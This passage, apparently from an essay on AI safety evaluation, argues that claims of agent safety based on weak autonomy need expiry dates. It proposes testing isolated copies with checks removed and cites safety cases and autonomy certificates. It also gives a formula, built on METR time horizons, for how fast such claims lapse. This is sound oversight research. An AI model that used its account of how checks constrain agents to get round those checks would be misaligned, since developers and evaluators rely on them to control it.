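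Next, the evaluator should ask for results from a securely isolated copy of the system with the checks and approvals removed. If the agent does nearly as well without them, its autonomy was limited mostly by permission, and the developer can't argue that the agent is safe because it is incapable. If it does much worse, the checks were making it reliable, and the evaluator should ask how hard it would be for others to build similar ones. A test suite that anyone can download offers less protection than a team of rare specialists, because it is easier to copy. The shop's shadow run served a similar purpose.

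Finally, the claim that weak autonomy provides a safety margin needs an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues' safety cases cover a fixed deployment window, and extending it requires a new assessment. Feng and colleagues propose certificates of an agent's maximum autonomy, which the developer would have to renew after changing the model, prompts, tools or environment. Renewal after such changes is not enough on its own, because other people's methods improve even if the developer changes nothing.

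A rough calculation can help set the date. Suppose a harmful project would take a person *L* hours, the agent's 50% horizon is *h* hours, and the horizon doubles every *d* months. If a workflow lets the agent handle projects *a* times as long, the time left before it has an even chance of completing the project is about

*d* × log₂(*L* / (*a* × *h*)) months

For a 96-hour project, a 12-hour horizon and a doubling time of four months, the claim holds for a year if the work isn't adapted to the agent. If a workflow multiplies the agent's reach by four (*a* = 4), the claim holds for only four months. The horizon is also uncertain, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extended up to 66 hours. At that value, the claim holds for about two months without a workflow and has already expired with one. These horizons come mostly from software tasks and are measured at a 50% success rate, which may be more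 than an attacker needs. The value of *a* has to come from testing the agent and workflow together. A developer who hasn't run that test can't say when the claim expires, and an evaluator shouldn't accept it for longer than the least favourable plausible figures allow.
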